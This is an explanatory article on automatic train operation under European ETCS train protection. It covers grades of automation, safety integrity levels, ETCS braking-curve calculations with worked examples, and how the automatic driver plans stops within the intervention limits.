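# Automatic train driving without a safety rating, supervised by ETCS train protection

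## What are automatic train operation, ETCS and safety integrity levels?

Automatic train operation (ATO) controls a train's traction and brakes, and on some trains its doors, in place of the driver. On Europe's main lines it works only with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises the train's speed and distance limits and applies the brakes when the train is about to exceed one. ETCS must meet the strictest safety integrity level on the railway's scale, while ATO has no rating on that scale. ETCS, ATO and a dedicated railway radio make up the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) publishes the ERTMS specifications, and EU law makes them binding.

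The reasons for using ATO are mostly commercial. ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023), known as SUBSET-125, lists higher line capacity, better timekeeping and lower energy use as expected benefits, but not greater safety.

### Why trains need protection

A steel wheel on a steel rail grips far less than a tyre on a road, and a train cannot steer around obstacles. A passenger train that slows from 160 km/h at a steady 0.8 metres per second squared takes about 1,230 metres to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration). From 300 km/h, it takes about 4,300 metres at the same deceleration. A car that brakes ten times as hard stops from 160 km/h in about 120 metres. Real distances also depend on gradient, weight and type of brake, but they are of the same order of magnitude. A driver at speed therefore often cannot see the place where the train would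 stop, so watching the track cannot be the main defence against a collision.

Railways therefore clear the track in advance. They divide a line into blocks, normally with no more than one train in each. Points and signals are controlled through an interlocking, equipment that prevents unsafe combinations such as two routes that cross. On a conventional line, lineside signals show the driver whether the next block is free. The driver can still miss a signal or take a curve too fast, so automatic train protection enforces the limits on how far and how fast the train may go, whether a person or a computer is driving. ETCS is the European standard for automatic train protection.

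### Movement authorities and the two ETCS levels

The basic unit of ETCS is the movement authority, which is permission for a train to run to a stated point. According to ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023), the permission usually ends at an "end of authority", where the target speed is zero. It can instead end at a "limit of authority", which the train may pass at a set speed because it is expected to have received new information by then. An authority consists of one or more sections, and a section can have a timer. When the timer runs out, that section lapses and the authority becomes shorter. There may be some margin between the end of authority and the danger point, which is the furthest point the front of the train can reach without creating a hazard.

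Trackside equipment determines how far a train may go, and on-board equipment keeps it from going further. On the trackside, the interlocking and train detection first establish that a stretch of track is free and its points locked. Neither is standardised at European level to the extent that ETCS is. The EU's amended technical specification for control-command and signalling (ERA, 2026) contains no interoperability requirements for interlockings, and for train detection it covers only the interfaces with other equipment. ETCS uses the output of these systems to transmit to the train how far it may go, in one of two main ways.

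At Level 1, ETCS is added to conventional lineside signalling. An electronic unit beside the track passes the signalling information to a balise, a transponder fixed to the track, which transmits it to trains passing over it. Trains receive information only at these fixed places, so if a signal clears just after a train has passed a balise, the on-board equipment does not receive the update until the next one. Some railways add a cable loop or a radio unit to transmit updates between balises.

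At Level 2, a radio block centre receives position reports from the trains in its area and sends each train its movement authority by radio. It can extend that authority at any moment. The railway can then do without lineside signals. Balises remain as position references. The train measures its distance from the last balise and corrects the accumulated error when it reaches the next one. Conventional train detection can still establish which track is occupied, or the radio block centre can rely on trains to report their position and confirm that they are complete. Older literature calls this second arrangement Level 3, but the current specifications include it in Level 2.

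The onboard ETCS equipment uses the authority and data about the line ahead and the train's brakes to calculate braking curves, which give the highest safe speed at each position. If the train is going too fast for its position, ETCS warns the driver. If the warning does not work, ETCS cuts traction or applies the brakes. The protection envelope is the range of speeds and positions within which ETCS lets the train move without intervening.

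The driver's responsibility depends on the mode of the on-board equipment. In Full Supervision mode, ETCS fully protects against excessive speed and against running past the end of the movement authority. In On Sight mode, the train has a movement authority, but another train may be standing on the track ahead, so the driver shares responsibility and must be able to stop before reaching it. In Automatic Driving mode (AD mode), ATO controls the traction and brakes while ETCS gives the same protection as in Full Supervision mode.

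### Grades of automation

Railway engineers classify automation into four grades of automation (GoA), according to how tasks are divided between staff and machines. The table follows the definitions in SUBSET-125, except that these do not specify who or what watches the track in GoA3 and GoA4, so those entries show usual practice.

| Grade | Who starts the train | Who drives | Who watches the track | Who handles failures |
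|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Driver, by engaging ATO | ATO | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | ATO | ATO | Sensors, or fences and platform doors that close off the track | Attendant on board |
| GoA4 | ATO | ATO | Sensors, or fences and platform doors that close off the track | Technical systems and staff elsewhere |

Either a person or ATO may work the doors at both GoA2 and GoA3, so door operation does not neatly separate the grades. The large step is from GoA2 to GoA3. A GoA2 driver may touch the controls very little, but stays in the cab to check that the track ahead is clear and to take over when something breaks. Before engaging ATO, the driver also has to make sure that passengers have finished boarding and that nothing is in the way. Above GoA2, the railway has to do all this another way.

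The binding specification does not cover that step. ERA limited the 2023 version of SUBSET-125 to GoA2 under ETCS Level 1 or Level 2, and excluded ATO on trains without on-board ETCS. According to ERA's *Amendment to the CCS TSI Enters into Force* (2026), a revised regulation took effect on 5 May 2026, with clearer transition rules and new references for testing. The regulation replaces version 1.0.0 of SUBSET-125 with version 1.1.0, but still describes ATO as a means of operating a train "up to Grade of Automation 2". *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), from the ERTMS Users Group, an association of railways, marks which requirements would apply at GoA3 and GoA4. It includes them for information only, because the railways have so far agreed only on the first two grades.

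### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) rates how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. It is based on the tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour. The European signalling standard EN 50129 divides the scale into four bands, each ten times stricter than the one below. The right-hand column converts the rates into years for a single unit running continuously.

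| Level | TFFR per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more, or no safety function | No SIL applies |

Across a whole fleet, the time between failures is much shorter. A thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours annually. At the upper limit of the SIL 1 failure rate, the function would fail dangerously fifty times a year across the fleet; at the SIL 4 limit, it would do so once in twenty years. The speed and distance supervision of ETCS belongs in the top row. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, has just replaced the 2018 edition of the standard with *EN 50129:2026*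 (2026), which has the same scope.

Failure rates suit components that wear out or break at random. A software fault, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and nobody can test a program for eleven thousand years to measure its failure rate. For software, the level therefore mostly prescribes which design methods developers must use, how thoroughly the program must be tested, and how independent the reviewers must be of the developers. A SIL 4 program has been built and checked using the most demanding methods in the standards, which is good evidence of a low failure rate but not a measurement of one.

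Basic Integrity is the class below SIL 1. It covers functions that don't affect safety, and safety functions for which a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour or higher is acceptable. Many engineers still call it by its older name, "SIL 0", which came from the software standard EN 50128. The 2026 amendment replaces EN 50128 in its list with a successor, EN 50716. The new name is better because "SIL 0" suggests that developers can do as they please. Basic Integrity software still needs written requirements, tests and quality management but, unlike software with a SIL, it carries no claim that dangerous failures will be rare.

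### How the specifications classify ATO

ATO falls into this lowest class because its specification, ERA's SUBSET-125, defines it as "a set of non-safety functions" for speed control, accurate stopping, door operation and other driver tasks. The specification leaves the safe enforcement of speed and distance limits to ETCS, and part of operational safety to "other safe systems". Door locking is one example. Under EU rules for rolling stock, a train can apply traction only when all its doors are closed and locked, whatever ATO commands.

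The railways' own ERTMS Users Group says more bluntly that "ATO is not a safety critical system". If the operational requirements for ATO turn out to contain a safety requirement, the group writes, another system must take it on. Its *ERTMS/ATO Glossary* of the same year also uses the phrase "non-safety-related driver functions" in its definition of on-board ATO.

EU law makes the same distinction. The specification, which ERA published in its amended form, lists the essential requirements that each part of the signalling system must meet. ETCS functions, both on board and trackside, must meet those for safety and technical compatibility, while ATO functions must meet only those for technical compatibility. ATO is still subject to scrutiny, because the same law requires a risk assessment of every control-command and signalling subsystem. Whether that assessment can properly conclude that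 the driving function needs no safety rating depends on what ETCS and the other systems actually catch.

### From metros to main lines

Trains had separate systems for driving and protection long before ETCS. London's Victoria line had them when it opened in 1968. Each train carried a safety box, which picked up coded currents from the running rails and tripped the emergency brake if the code vanished or the train went faster than the code allowed. A separate auto-driver box drove the train, taking its instructions from short "command spots" along the track. The operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed the start buttons, an arrangement now called GoA2. Lille went further in 1983, opening a metro with no staff on its trains.

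Such a design is easier to use on a metro, where one operator runs a few types of train on a closed line, and tunnels, fences and sometimes platform doors keep people off the track. The main-line specifications take their vocabulary from metros. The ERTMS Users Group notes that it took over an existing definition of grade of automation and deleted the words "Urban Guided Transport". ERA cites urban systems as the demonstration that ATO raises capacity and saves energy. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from railways without freight trains, level crossings or foreign locomotives. On a main line, trains with and without ATO must share the track, and any train with ATO has to work with any trackside ATO, whoever made it.

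ATO over ETCS remains uncommon on main lines at the end of 2026. Thameslink, a commuter railway that crosses London from north to south, has carried passengers under it on its central section since 2018. In Hamburg, Deutsche Bahn and Siemens presented four S-Bahn trains with ATO over ETCS in October 2021, each with a driver in the cab. Deutsche Bahn's plans for the Stuttgart rail hub also include ATO at GoA2. Much of the current work concerns the protection layer, which must be in place before ATO can drive. Bahnblogstelle's *ÖBB nutzen ETCS auf Wiener Stammstrecke im Regelbetrieb* (2026) reports that the Vienna S-Bahn has run under ETCS without light signals between Praterstern and Floridsdorf since September. Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026) reports that the first services on Britain's East Coast Main Line began to use in-cab signalling in August, between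 Welwyn and Hitchin. Research has gone well beyond GoA2. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, reports that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners have shown GoA4 to be technically possible on ordinary railway infrastructure. They showed this in a research project, not a timetabled service, and no binding European specification yet covers such a train.

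## How does ETCS calculate the limit a train may not cross?

ETCS protects a train by commanding the train's own brakes, so it must give the command while there is still room for them to act. Several times a second, the on-board computer calculates how far the train would run if it commanded the emergency brake at that moment, and compares the result with the distance left.

Chapter 3.13 of SUBSET-026, the main ETCS specification, prescribes the calculation. Before Baseline 3, the third generation of the specifications, each manufacturer used its own method. According to ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the same train could therefore have different braking distances depending on who had supplied its ETCS equipment. Agreeing on one method took more than ten years, partly because the safety margins in the old national systems often could not be divided between the track and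 the train, which are the responsibility of different companies under EU law.

### Speed limits and stopping points

ETCS starts with the speed limits along the line. Several can apply at the same place: the permanent line speed, a temporary restriction, a limit for heavy axle loads, a restriction at a level crossing, and the train's own maximum. ETCS takes the lowest at each position and joins them into the most restrictive speed profile. The train may accelerate to a higher limit only once its last vehicle has passed the point where that limit begins.

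Each place where the profile drops is a target, which *An algorithm for braking curve calculations in ERTMS train protection systems* (2006) defines as a position combined with an allowed speed. The end of authority is also a target. The driver should stop there, while the emergency brake must stop the train before a second point, the supervised location, which may be further on. Some railways keep a stretch of track, called an overlap, free beyond the end of authority, and the supervised location is then the end of the overlap. Without an overlap, it is the danger point, or the end of authority itself if the trackside has sent no danger point.

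A train usually has several targets ahead of it. ETCS calculates a curve for each and applies the most restrictive one. This is not always the one for the nearest target, because a stop two kilometres away can require earlier braking than a slight speed reduction one kilometre away.

### How much braking can ETCS count on?

The next input is the safe deceleration, which ERA defines as the deceleration that the train is assumed to achieve "with a certain confidence level". It is well below what the train normally achieves. For trains with a known make-up, such as multiple units, the calculation begins with the nominal emergency deceleration, which the train has on dry rails with every brake working. ETCS then reduces this figure with two correction factors:

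safe brake deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet)]

The factor K_dry accounts for variation in brake performance on dry rails. Friction varies between brake pads, pressure varies between cylinders, and components occasionally fail. Engineers calculate the factor by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for such quantities over a very large number of simulated stops. *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS* (Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau, 2011) describes such a method for the French railway SNCF, starting from a safety target. The infrastructure manager chooses the confidence level, up to 99.9999999 per cent. At that level, the brakes should fall short of the assumed deceleration in no more than one emergency application in a billion. The accuracy of this figure depends on the distributions used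 in the simulation, because nobody can test a billion stops.

This number is easy to confuse with the failure rate of the ETCS on-board equipment, which is also 10⁻⁹, but per hour. The failure rate covers equipment that fails to command the brakes when it should, while the confidence level covers brakes that receive the command but perform badly. Safe braking depends on both, and ERA warns against treating one as evidence of the other.

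K_wet accounts for wet rails. ERA explains that braking on wet rail is still extremely hard to model statistically, so this factor comes from track tests of the wheel slide protection, the system that stops wheels from locking. The infrastructure manager again chooses the weight w. At w = 0 the full wet-rail reduction applies, and at w = 1 none of it does. The handbook to ERA's braking-curve calculator lists w = 0 and the strictest confidence level as the default values (ERA, 2024).

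The factors for real trains can be severe. *Parameter des Gamma-Bremsmodell für die MIREO R 3 Teiler* (Manlik, 2025) lists them for a three-car Siemens regional train that can run alone or coupled to up to three others. The table shows the values between 140 and 160 km/h at the strictest confidence level. The last column gives the product of the factors when w = 0.

| Units coupled | Nominal deceleration (m/s²) | K_dry | K_wet | Safe brake deceleration (m/s²) |
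|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

ETCS assumes that a single unit achieves less than half of its nominal braking, and that four units together achieve about three quarters. This is probably because a longer train has more independent brakes, so one failed component removes a smaller share of its braking power. The confidence level matters just as much. If the infrastructure manager accepted a shortfall in one stop out of ten thousand, K_dry for the single unit would rise from 0.59 to 0.88, and its calculated braking distance would fall by about a third.

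ETCS can also cap the brake deceleration it assumes when the driver selects slippery rail or the trackside announces an area of reduced adhesion. ERA's handbook gives a default cap of 1.0 m/s² for passenger trains with a brake that does not rely on wheel grip, such as a magnet pressed onto the rail, and 0.7 m/s² for the other two classes of train. A cap changes the calculation only if it is lower than the deceleration already in use. A cap of 0.7 m/s² would cut the four-unit train's deceleration by almost a third and leave the single unit's unchanged. Leaves or ice can reduce grip further than these values allow for.

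Finally, ETCS adjusts the deceleration for the gradient, which the trackside sends to the train as a series of constant slopes. A downhill slope of 10‰, or one metre in a hundred, takes just under 0.1 m/s² off the deceleration. A long train may be on several slopes at once. ERTMS Users Group's *Gradient segmentation* (2024) notes that SUBSET-026 then requires the lowest gradient value anywhere under the train, so ETCS treats the whole train as being on the steepest downhill stretch. ETCS also allows for the rotating mass of the wheels and motors, which reduces a slope's effect on the train's speed. It assumes little rotating mass downhill and a lot uphill, the unfavourable choice in both cases.

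### From the deceleration curve to the intervention limit

With the safe deceleration, ETCS can draw the emergency brake deceleration curve (EBD). It starts at the target and works backwards. While the deceleration is constant, the distance needed is

distance = (speed² − target speed²) / (2 × safe deceleration)

which gives a parabola. Brakes perform differently at different speeds and the slope changes along the line, so the full EBD consists of several parabolic arcs joined end to end. At a stopping point it reaches zero at the supervised location.

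A train on the EBD must already be braking fully, so ETCS has to act earlier, at the emergency brake intervention limit (EBI). Between the command and the full braking effort, traction dies away and the brake force builds up as air pressure changes through the train. For the Siemens unit, Manlik gives 1.2 seconds for the traction cut-off and 1.75 seconds for the emergency brake. These times overlap, so ETCS doesn't simply add them. It also models the gradual build-up as an "equivalent" time with no braking, followed by the full force.

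ETCS makes unfavourable assumptions about the train's motion during the delay. If the train is accelerating at the time of the calculation, ETCS assumes that it will continue to do so throughout the delay. ETCS also raises the measured speed by the largest error the measurement may have, which is 2.98 per cent at 160 km/h. An infrastructure manager can permit on-board equipment to leave out this speed allowance.

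The train's position is also uncertain, because the distance measured since the last balise may be wrong by up to 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance travelled. After a kilometre, the front of the train could be up to 55 metres ahead of its estimated position. ETCS supervises the EBI against this furthest possible position, called the max safe front end. When the next balise corrects the error, the limit suddenly moves away from the train by about the same amount.

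The EBI is the edge of the protection envelope. It can be plotted as a curve of speed against distance, but the computer calculates only one point on it, the location where the train, at its current speed, would have to brake.

### An example at 160 km/h

Take a train running at 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, on level track towards a stopping point, with a safe deceleration of 0.7 m/s². The EBD gives the braking distance:

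44.4² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,411 m

Suppose traction cut-off and brake build-up together cause a delay of 4 seconds. The train covers another 178 metres in that time, so ETCS must command the emergency brake about 1,589 metres before the supervised location.

This calculation omits most of the complications of the real one. It assumes that deceleration is the same at every speed, that the train is not accelerating, and that ETCS knows its speed and position exactly. Allowing for the permitted speed error adds about 90 metres to the distance. The position error a kilometre after the last balise adds 55 metres, and a downhill slope of 10‰ adds roughly 230. Together these would move the intervention point to nearly 2,000 metres before the supervised location for the same train and brakes.

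### The limits in front of the emergency brake

Emergency stops are uncomfortable, and frequent ones can damage the train and the track. ETCS therefore calculates further limits ahead of the EBI, each giving the driver or the equipment time to avoid reaching the next. The table continues the example for a train on which ETCS commands only the emergency brake. It uses ERA's intervals for passenger trains, with the warning 2 seconds before the intervention.

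| Limit | Metres before the supervised location | Effect when the train passes it at 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | 2,166 | The display invites the driver to brake |
| Permitted speed | 1,766 | The display shows that the train is too fast |
| Warning | 1,678 | A warning sounds |
| EBI | 1,589 | ETCS commands the emergency brake |

The driver has 9 seconds from the indication to the permitted speed limit, and another 4 seconds before the intervention. A driver who responds to the indication should never hear the warning.

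Many trains also have a service brake intervention limit, at which ETCS commands the ordinary brake early enough for it to take effect before the train reaches the EBI. In AD mode, ETCS suppresses this command. In an example from ERA's handbook, a train at 160 km/h reaches the indication 1,745 metres before the end of authority, the permitted speed limit at 1,364, the warning at 1,275, the service brake intervention at 1,186 and the EBI at 1,098. The last three gaps are each about 89 metres, or two seconds. The emergency brake can come in this late because the EBD reaches zero at the supervised location, which in this example is 150 metres beyond the end of authority.

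Railways can also permit a guidance curve for the driver's comfort. It uses normal service braking, which is gentler than the braking the other limits may require, and lowers the permitted speed to match. This reduces capacity because trains begin to brake earlier. *Modellierung von Guidance Curves für den Digitalen Knoten Stuttgart* (2026) describes brake models for six families of multiple unit in the Stuttgart rail hub. The designers had to balance safety, capacity and a braking pattern that drivers can follow comfortably.

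### Ceiling, target and release speed monitoring

When a train is far from any target, braking distances do not matter, so ETCS compares the train's speed only with the most restrictive speed profile. This is called ceiling speed monitoring. ETCS warns the driver if the train goes somewhat over the limit and brakes if the excess grows. The margins are wider at high speed.

At the indication limit, ETCS changes to target speed monitoring. All the limits derived from the braking curves then apply, and the permitted speed on the display falls as the train approaches the target. If a new movement authority arrives in time, the stopping target moves further away, and ETCS can return to ceiling speed monitoring.

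ETCS supervises the furthest possible position of the train's front, so with 55 metres of uncertainty it may force a train to stop well short of where it should. At Level 1 this can leave the train stranded, because the balise that would give it a new authority is still ahead. Railways can therefore set a release speed. Within a short distance of the end of authority, the train may continue at up to this speed even where the braking curves would already require a lower one. In ERA's example screen, this release speed monitoring begins 51 metres before the end of authority, at 30 km/h.

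Because the train could now run past the end of authority, ETCS adds a second defence by "tripping" the train, which means commanding the emergency brake as soon as it detects that the train has passed that point. The release speed has to be low enough for the train to stop before the supervised location. If that location is 100 metres beyond the point where the train is tripped, the example train, braking at 0.7 m/s² after a 4-second delay, could have a release speed of about 34 km/h. It would run 37 metres during the delay and 63 while braking. With no space beyond the end of authority, the same calculation would give a release speed close to zero.

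The trackside can send a fixed release speed, which the infrastructure manager must justify, or leave the on-board computer to calculate one. The computer has to calculate it by iteration, because the release speed affects a distance used in the calculation. *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools* (Mentre, Pinte and Pottier, 2012) uses the release speed as a test case for software that models ETCS mathematically. It describes braking curves as a big challenge for such models, because programmers often have to write the calculations in an ordinary language such as C. A SIL 4 rating therefore covers a lot of complex arithmetic as well as a simple comparison of speed with a limit.

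### Why freight trains get wider margins

The correction factors K_dry and K_wet apply only to trains whose make-up is known in advance, which ERA calls gamma trains. A freight train may have different wagons every day, and nobody can prepare a deceleration profile for each combination. Instead, before departure, the driver or another member of staff enters the train's brake percentage, which is the sum of the wagons' "braked weights" divided by the train's total weight. Trains described this way are called lambda trains.

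The brake percentage is a crude measure derived from stopping distances in tests. *Braking questions*, by the International Union of Railways (UIC), notes that the actual deceleration cannot be determined from it and can vary widely. Railways across Europe also calculate the percentage in different ways, which UIC's *Unified Braking Scheme* (2022) tried to address. ETCS uses one formula for all trains, valid only up to 200 km/h, to convert the percentage into a deceleration profile and a build-up time. ERA describes the results as "pure mathematical artefacts without any physical meaning", though UIC checked the formula against braking distances measured on many types of train.

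The infrastructure manager then multiplies the converted deceleration by correction factors for speed and train length, and can lengthen the build-up time. These factors apply to every train of the same broad type, whatever its brakes are like, so they may have to be set for the train with the worst brakes. ERA's examples below show the effect on braking distance for three trains running at 160 km/h down a 10‰ slope, with ETCS commanding only the emergency brake. The EBI distances are ERA's totals minus the driver's reaction times.

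| Train | Brake data | Indication to target (m) | EBI to target (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-coach passenger train | Deceleration profile | 2,107 | 1,529 |
| The same passenger train | Brake percentage | 2,464 | 1,886 |
| 400-metre freight train | Brake percentage | 2,961 | 2,103 |

The passenger train needs 357 metres more only because ETCS has poorer information about it, and just 67 of those metres come from a longer assumed build-up time. The freight train's brakes also respond more slowly. A European freight train transmits the brake command as a drop in air pressure along a pipe, so the front wagons brake before the rear ones. On long, heavy trains, the brakes are often set to build up slowly to keep the rear from running into the front. ERA gives an equivalent build-up time of 12.8 seconds for a 600-metre train in this setting. At 100 km/h, such a train covers more than 350 metres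 before the calculation includes any braking.

A gamma train's margin corresponds to a stated probability, at least on dry rails. For a lambda train, ERA concedes that the reliability of the EBD is "not quantified" and may differ from one type of train to another, so we cannot conclude that freight trains are better protected. Infrastructure managers also use the factors to fit the ETCS curves to their old signalling, and the railways have never agreed on default values, so the margin reflects national practice as well as brake physics.

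Engineers have been trying to recover the part of this distance that does not come from uncertainty about the brakes. Marek (2024), in *ETCS Braking curves*, identified two assumptions that ETCS could do without, one of which was a fixed brake build-up time. Baseline 3 allowed time for full brake force to build up even when a train had to slow only slightly, whereas Baseline 4 calculates the build-up time for each target from the required drop in speed. The developers checked the new formula against more than 4,000 brake measurements, and Dutch drivers tried it in a simulator.

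The other assumption is that a train keeps its present speed until the emergency brake takes hold, even if it is already slowing down. Marek's example is a 673-metre freight train that is using 37 per cent of its full service braking and will stop 32 metres before the end of authority. ETCS does not count this braking when it calculates the limits, so it can intervene against a train that would have stopped in time. A change to count the measured deceleration was still under discussion in September 2024, and Marek gave 2027, with a question mark, as the date for a solution. *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour* (Marek and Bartholomeus, 2024) lists it among several open questions, together with the worst-case gradient under the train and the handling of adhesion. Until the specifications change, a driver or program under ETCS has to brake earlier or harder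 than the stop requires.

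## How does the automatic driver work inside that limit?

ATO plans the train's speed so that ETCS never needs to intervene, then controls the traction and brakes to follow the plan. ERA's SUBSET-125 defines what information ATO receives, what it must achieve and when it must return control to the driver. It leaves most of the driving technique to the manufacturer.

### Route and timetable data

Before departure, the on-board ATO unit contacts the trackside ATO by radio and receives segment profiles and a journey profile. Each segment profile covers one stretch of track and lists its speed limits, gradients, curves, tunnels, balises, platforms and exact stopping places. The journey profile covers one train's trip and lists the segments it will run over, the times at which it should reach and leave each timing point, the minimum stopping time at each station and the side on which the doors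 should open. It also lists temporary conditions, such as an extra speed restriction, a slippery stretch or a zone where ATO may not drive.

UNISIG's *ERTMS/ATO*, an interface specification from an association of signalling manufacturers, defines these profiles field by field. It gives positions in centimetres, speed limits in steps of 5 km/h and rail adhesion in six categories.

Segment profiles rarely change, so the on-board unit can store them and check their version numbers to find outdated ones. Traffic controllers can change the journey profile while the train is running, to reroute it, skip a stop or hold it at a station. If they add a stop when the train is already too close to brake for it, ATO ignores the new stop and informs the trackside.

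ETCS receives a separate description of the line, and the infrastructure manager has to keep the two descriptions consistent. ATO can check only part of that consistency. ETCS reports the next balises on the route, and if the segment profiles do not contain them, ATO treats the route as wrong and starts to disengage.

### Starting, and stopping at stations and signals

The driver can engage ATO only when the doors are closed and locked, the time for the station stop is over, ETCS is in Full Supervision or AD mode and is not commanding the brakes, and the driver's traction and brake lever is not in the brake position. At a platform, the movement authority must also reach far enough for the whole train to leave the platform, so that it does not stop again with its last coaches still alongside. The driver then presses a button, ETCS changes to AD mode and ATO starts the train. The driver can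 also engage ATO while the train is moving.

At a station, ATO stops the train, requests the holding brake and disengages, even if the train has missed the stopping place. The driver corrects the position if necessary and engages ATO again for departure. At a signal or other end of authority, ATO stays engaged. According to the ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Scenarios* (2023), ETCS then receives a longer movement authority, ATO calculates a new speed profile, and the train moves off without any action by the driver.

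### Three speed calculations

While the train is moving, ATO makes three calculations and combines them into one speed profile. A fourth function turns this profile into traction and brake commands.

| Function | Purpose | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable speed | Reach each timing point on time with as little energy as possible | How to use the data to find the best speed |
| Maximum speed | Avoid ETCS intervention | How to set a speed within the ETCS limits |
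| Stopping profile | Stop at the right place | The stopping algorithm |
| Traction and brake control | Follow the resulting profile | How to match commands to the train and avoid switching between power and brakes too often |

The timetable calculation allows a train to coast instead of running at the speed limit when it has time to spare. It accounts for resistance from gradients, curves and tunnels, for limits on the electric current, and for altitude, which affects the power of a combustion engine.

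ATO's maximum speed depends on how ETCS is supervising the train. ATO must stay at or below the permitted speed in ceiling speed monitoring, and at or below the release speed in release speed monitoring. In target speed monitoring, which applies as the train brakes for a target, ATO may pass the permitted speed and warning limits but must not reach the EBI.

Two manufacturers can meet this specification with trains that drive quite differently, because it sets the limits and the data but not how smoothly or accurately the train runs, or how close it gets to the EBI.

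### How ATO predicts the intervention limit

ETCS sends ATO the location of the EBI for the train's current speed. This is enough to decide whether to brake now, but ATO has to plan the whole stop. At 160 km/h, it therefore also needs the EBI locations for lower speeds, such as 100 km/h and 50 km/h.

The automatic driver estimates the EBI at each speed by repeating ETCS's calculation with data that ETCS supplies. It first calculates the EBD, then derives the EBI from it.

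UNISIG's *ERTMS/ATO ATO-OB / ETCS-OB FFFIS Application Layer* (2023) specifies the link that carries these data between the two on-board systems. ETCS sends two packets every 200 milliseconds. The first contains the location of the EBI, the gradients, adhesion limits and speed limits ahead, the end of authority, the supervised location, the delay times, and the train's speed, acceleration and possible speed error. The second contains the safe decelerations, which can change along the line, for example where the railway forbids a special brake. Both packets have timestamps so that ATO can correct for the train's movement, which at 160 km/h is about 9 metres between one packet and the next.

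In the other direction, ATO sends ETCS a one-bit request for AD mode, information for the driver's display and requests for data the driver must enter. None of these messages changes the limits ETCS supervises. If the regular packets stop for a second, the receiving system treats the connection as lost. ETCS then leaves AD mode, or ATO goes into its failure state. The example train would cover 44 metres in that second.

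ATO can predict the EBI this way only as far as the current movement authority extends. Its timetable calculation extends to the next stops, and beyond the authority it has to rely on the segment profiles. If the prediction is wrong, the real limit doesn't change, because ETCS calculates and enforces that limit itself.

### Stopping the example train

Take again the train running at 160 km/h on level track, with a safe deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and a 4-second delay before the emergency brake takes full effect. Suppose ATO brakes it at a steady 0.5 m/s² with the service brake and aims for the supervised location. It must start braking at

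44.4² / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 1,975 m

before that point. The EBI at this speed lies at 1,589 metres, so ATO seems to have 386 metres to spare.

The margin shrinks as the train slows. At any speed v, in metres per second, the two distances from the supervised location are

service braking: v² / (2 × 0.5) = v²

EBI: v² / (2 × 0.7) + 4v ≈ 0.714v² + 4v

The service braking distance is the longer of the two only when 0.286v² is greater than 4v, which is above 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). Below that speed, the braking curve crosses the EBI, and ETCS would command the emergency brake on a train that was slowing down normally and would have stopped in time. Braking distance falls with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the 4-second delay falls only in proportion to it, so the delay accounts for most of the EBI distance close to a standstill.

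ATO can avoid the crossing by aiming for a point x metres short of the supervised location. It then needs

v² + x ≥ 0.714v² + 4v, or x ≥ 4v − 0.286v²

at every speed. The right-hand side is largest at 7 m/s, about 25 km/h, where it equals 28 − 14 = 14 metres. The train must therefore aim at least 14 metres short.

| Speed (km/h) | EBI (m before the supervised location) | Service braking, aimed at that location (m) | Service braking, aimed 14 m short (m) |
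|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1,589 | 1,975 | 1,989 |
| 100 | 662 | 772 | 786 |
| 50 | 193 | 193 | 207 |
| 25 | 62 | 48 | 62 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 | 22 |

For a safe deceleration a, a gentler service deceleration b and a delay T, the same algebra gives

x = T² × a × b / (2 × (a − b))

Because T is squared, a brake that builds up slowly makes x much larger. With the same two decelerations, the 12.8-second build-up time that ERA gives for a long freight train would raise x from 14 to 143 metres. Harder service braking also increases x. At 0.6 m/s², the example train would have to aim 34 metres short.

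These figures leave out the uncertainty about the train's position, which ATO has to add. With 5 metres of error just after a balise, 14 metres becomes 19, and with 55 metres of error a kilometre later, it becomes 69. An overlap beyond the end of authority offsets this distance, so if the supervised location is 19 metres further on, a train with a 5-metre error can stop at the end of authority itself.

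SUBSET-125 provides for this gap by requiring ATO to stop a set distance before the end of authority. The segment profile specifies the distance, in a field that UNISIG defines in centimetres. Each segment profile has one value for all trains on that stretch. A distance that suits a passenger train may be too short for a freight train with slow brakes, and ATO must then brake more gently near the end or stop earlier. Setting the distance for the slowest brakes would avoid this, but every other train would stop further back than necessary, which can be a problem where a platform ends close to a signal.

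### What changes in AD mode

A human driver could not brake the example train like this without setting off alarms. If the driver stopped 14 metres short, the train would exceed the permitted speed from about 94 km/h almost down to a standstill, and the warning limit from about 66 km/h. To stay within the permitted speed throughout, the driver would have to aim 56 metres short at the same rate of braking.

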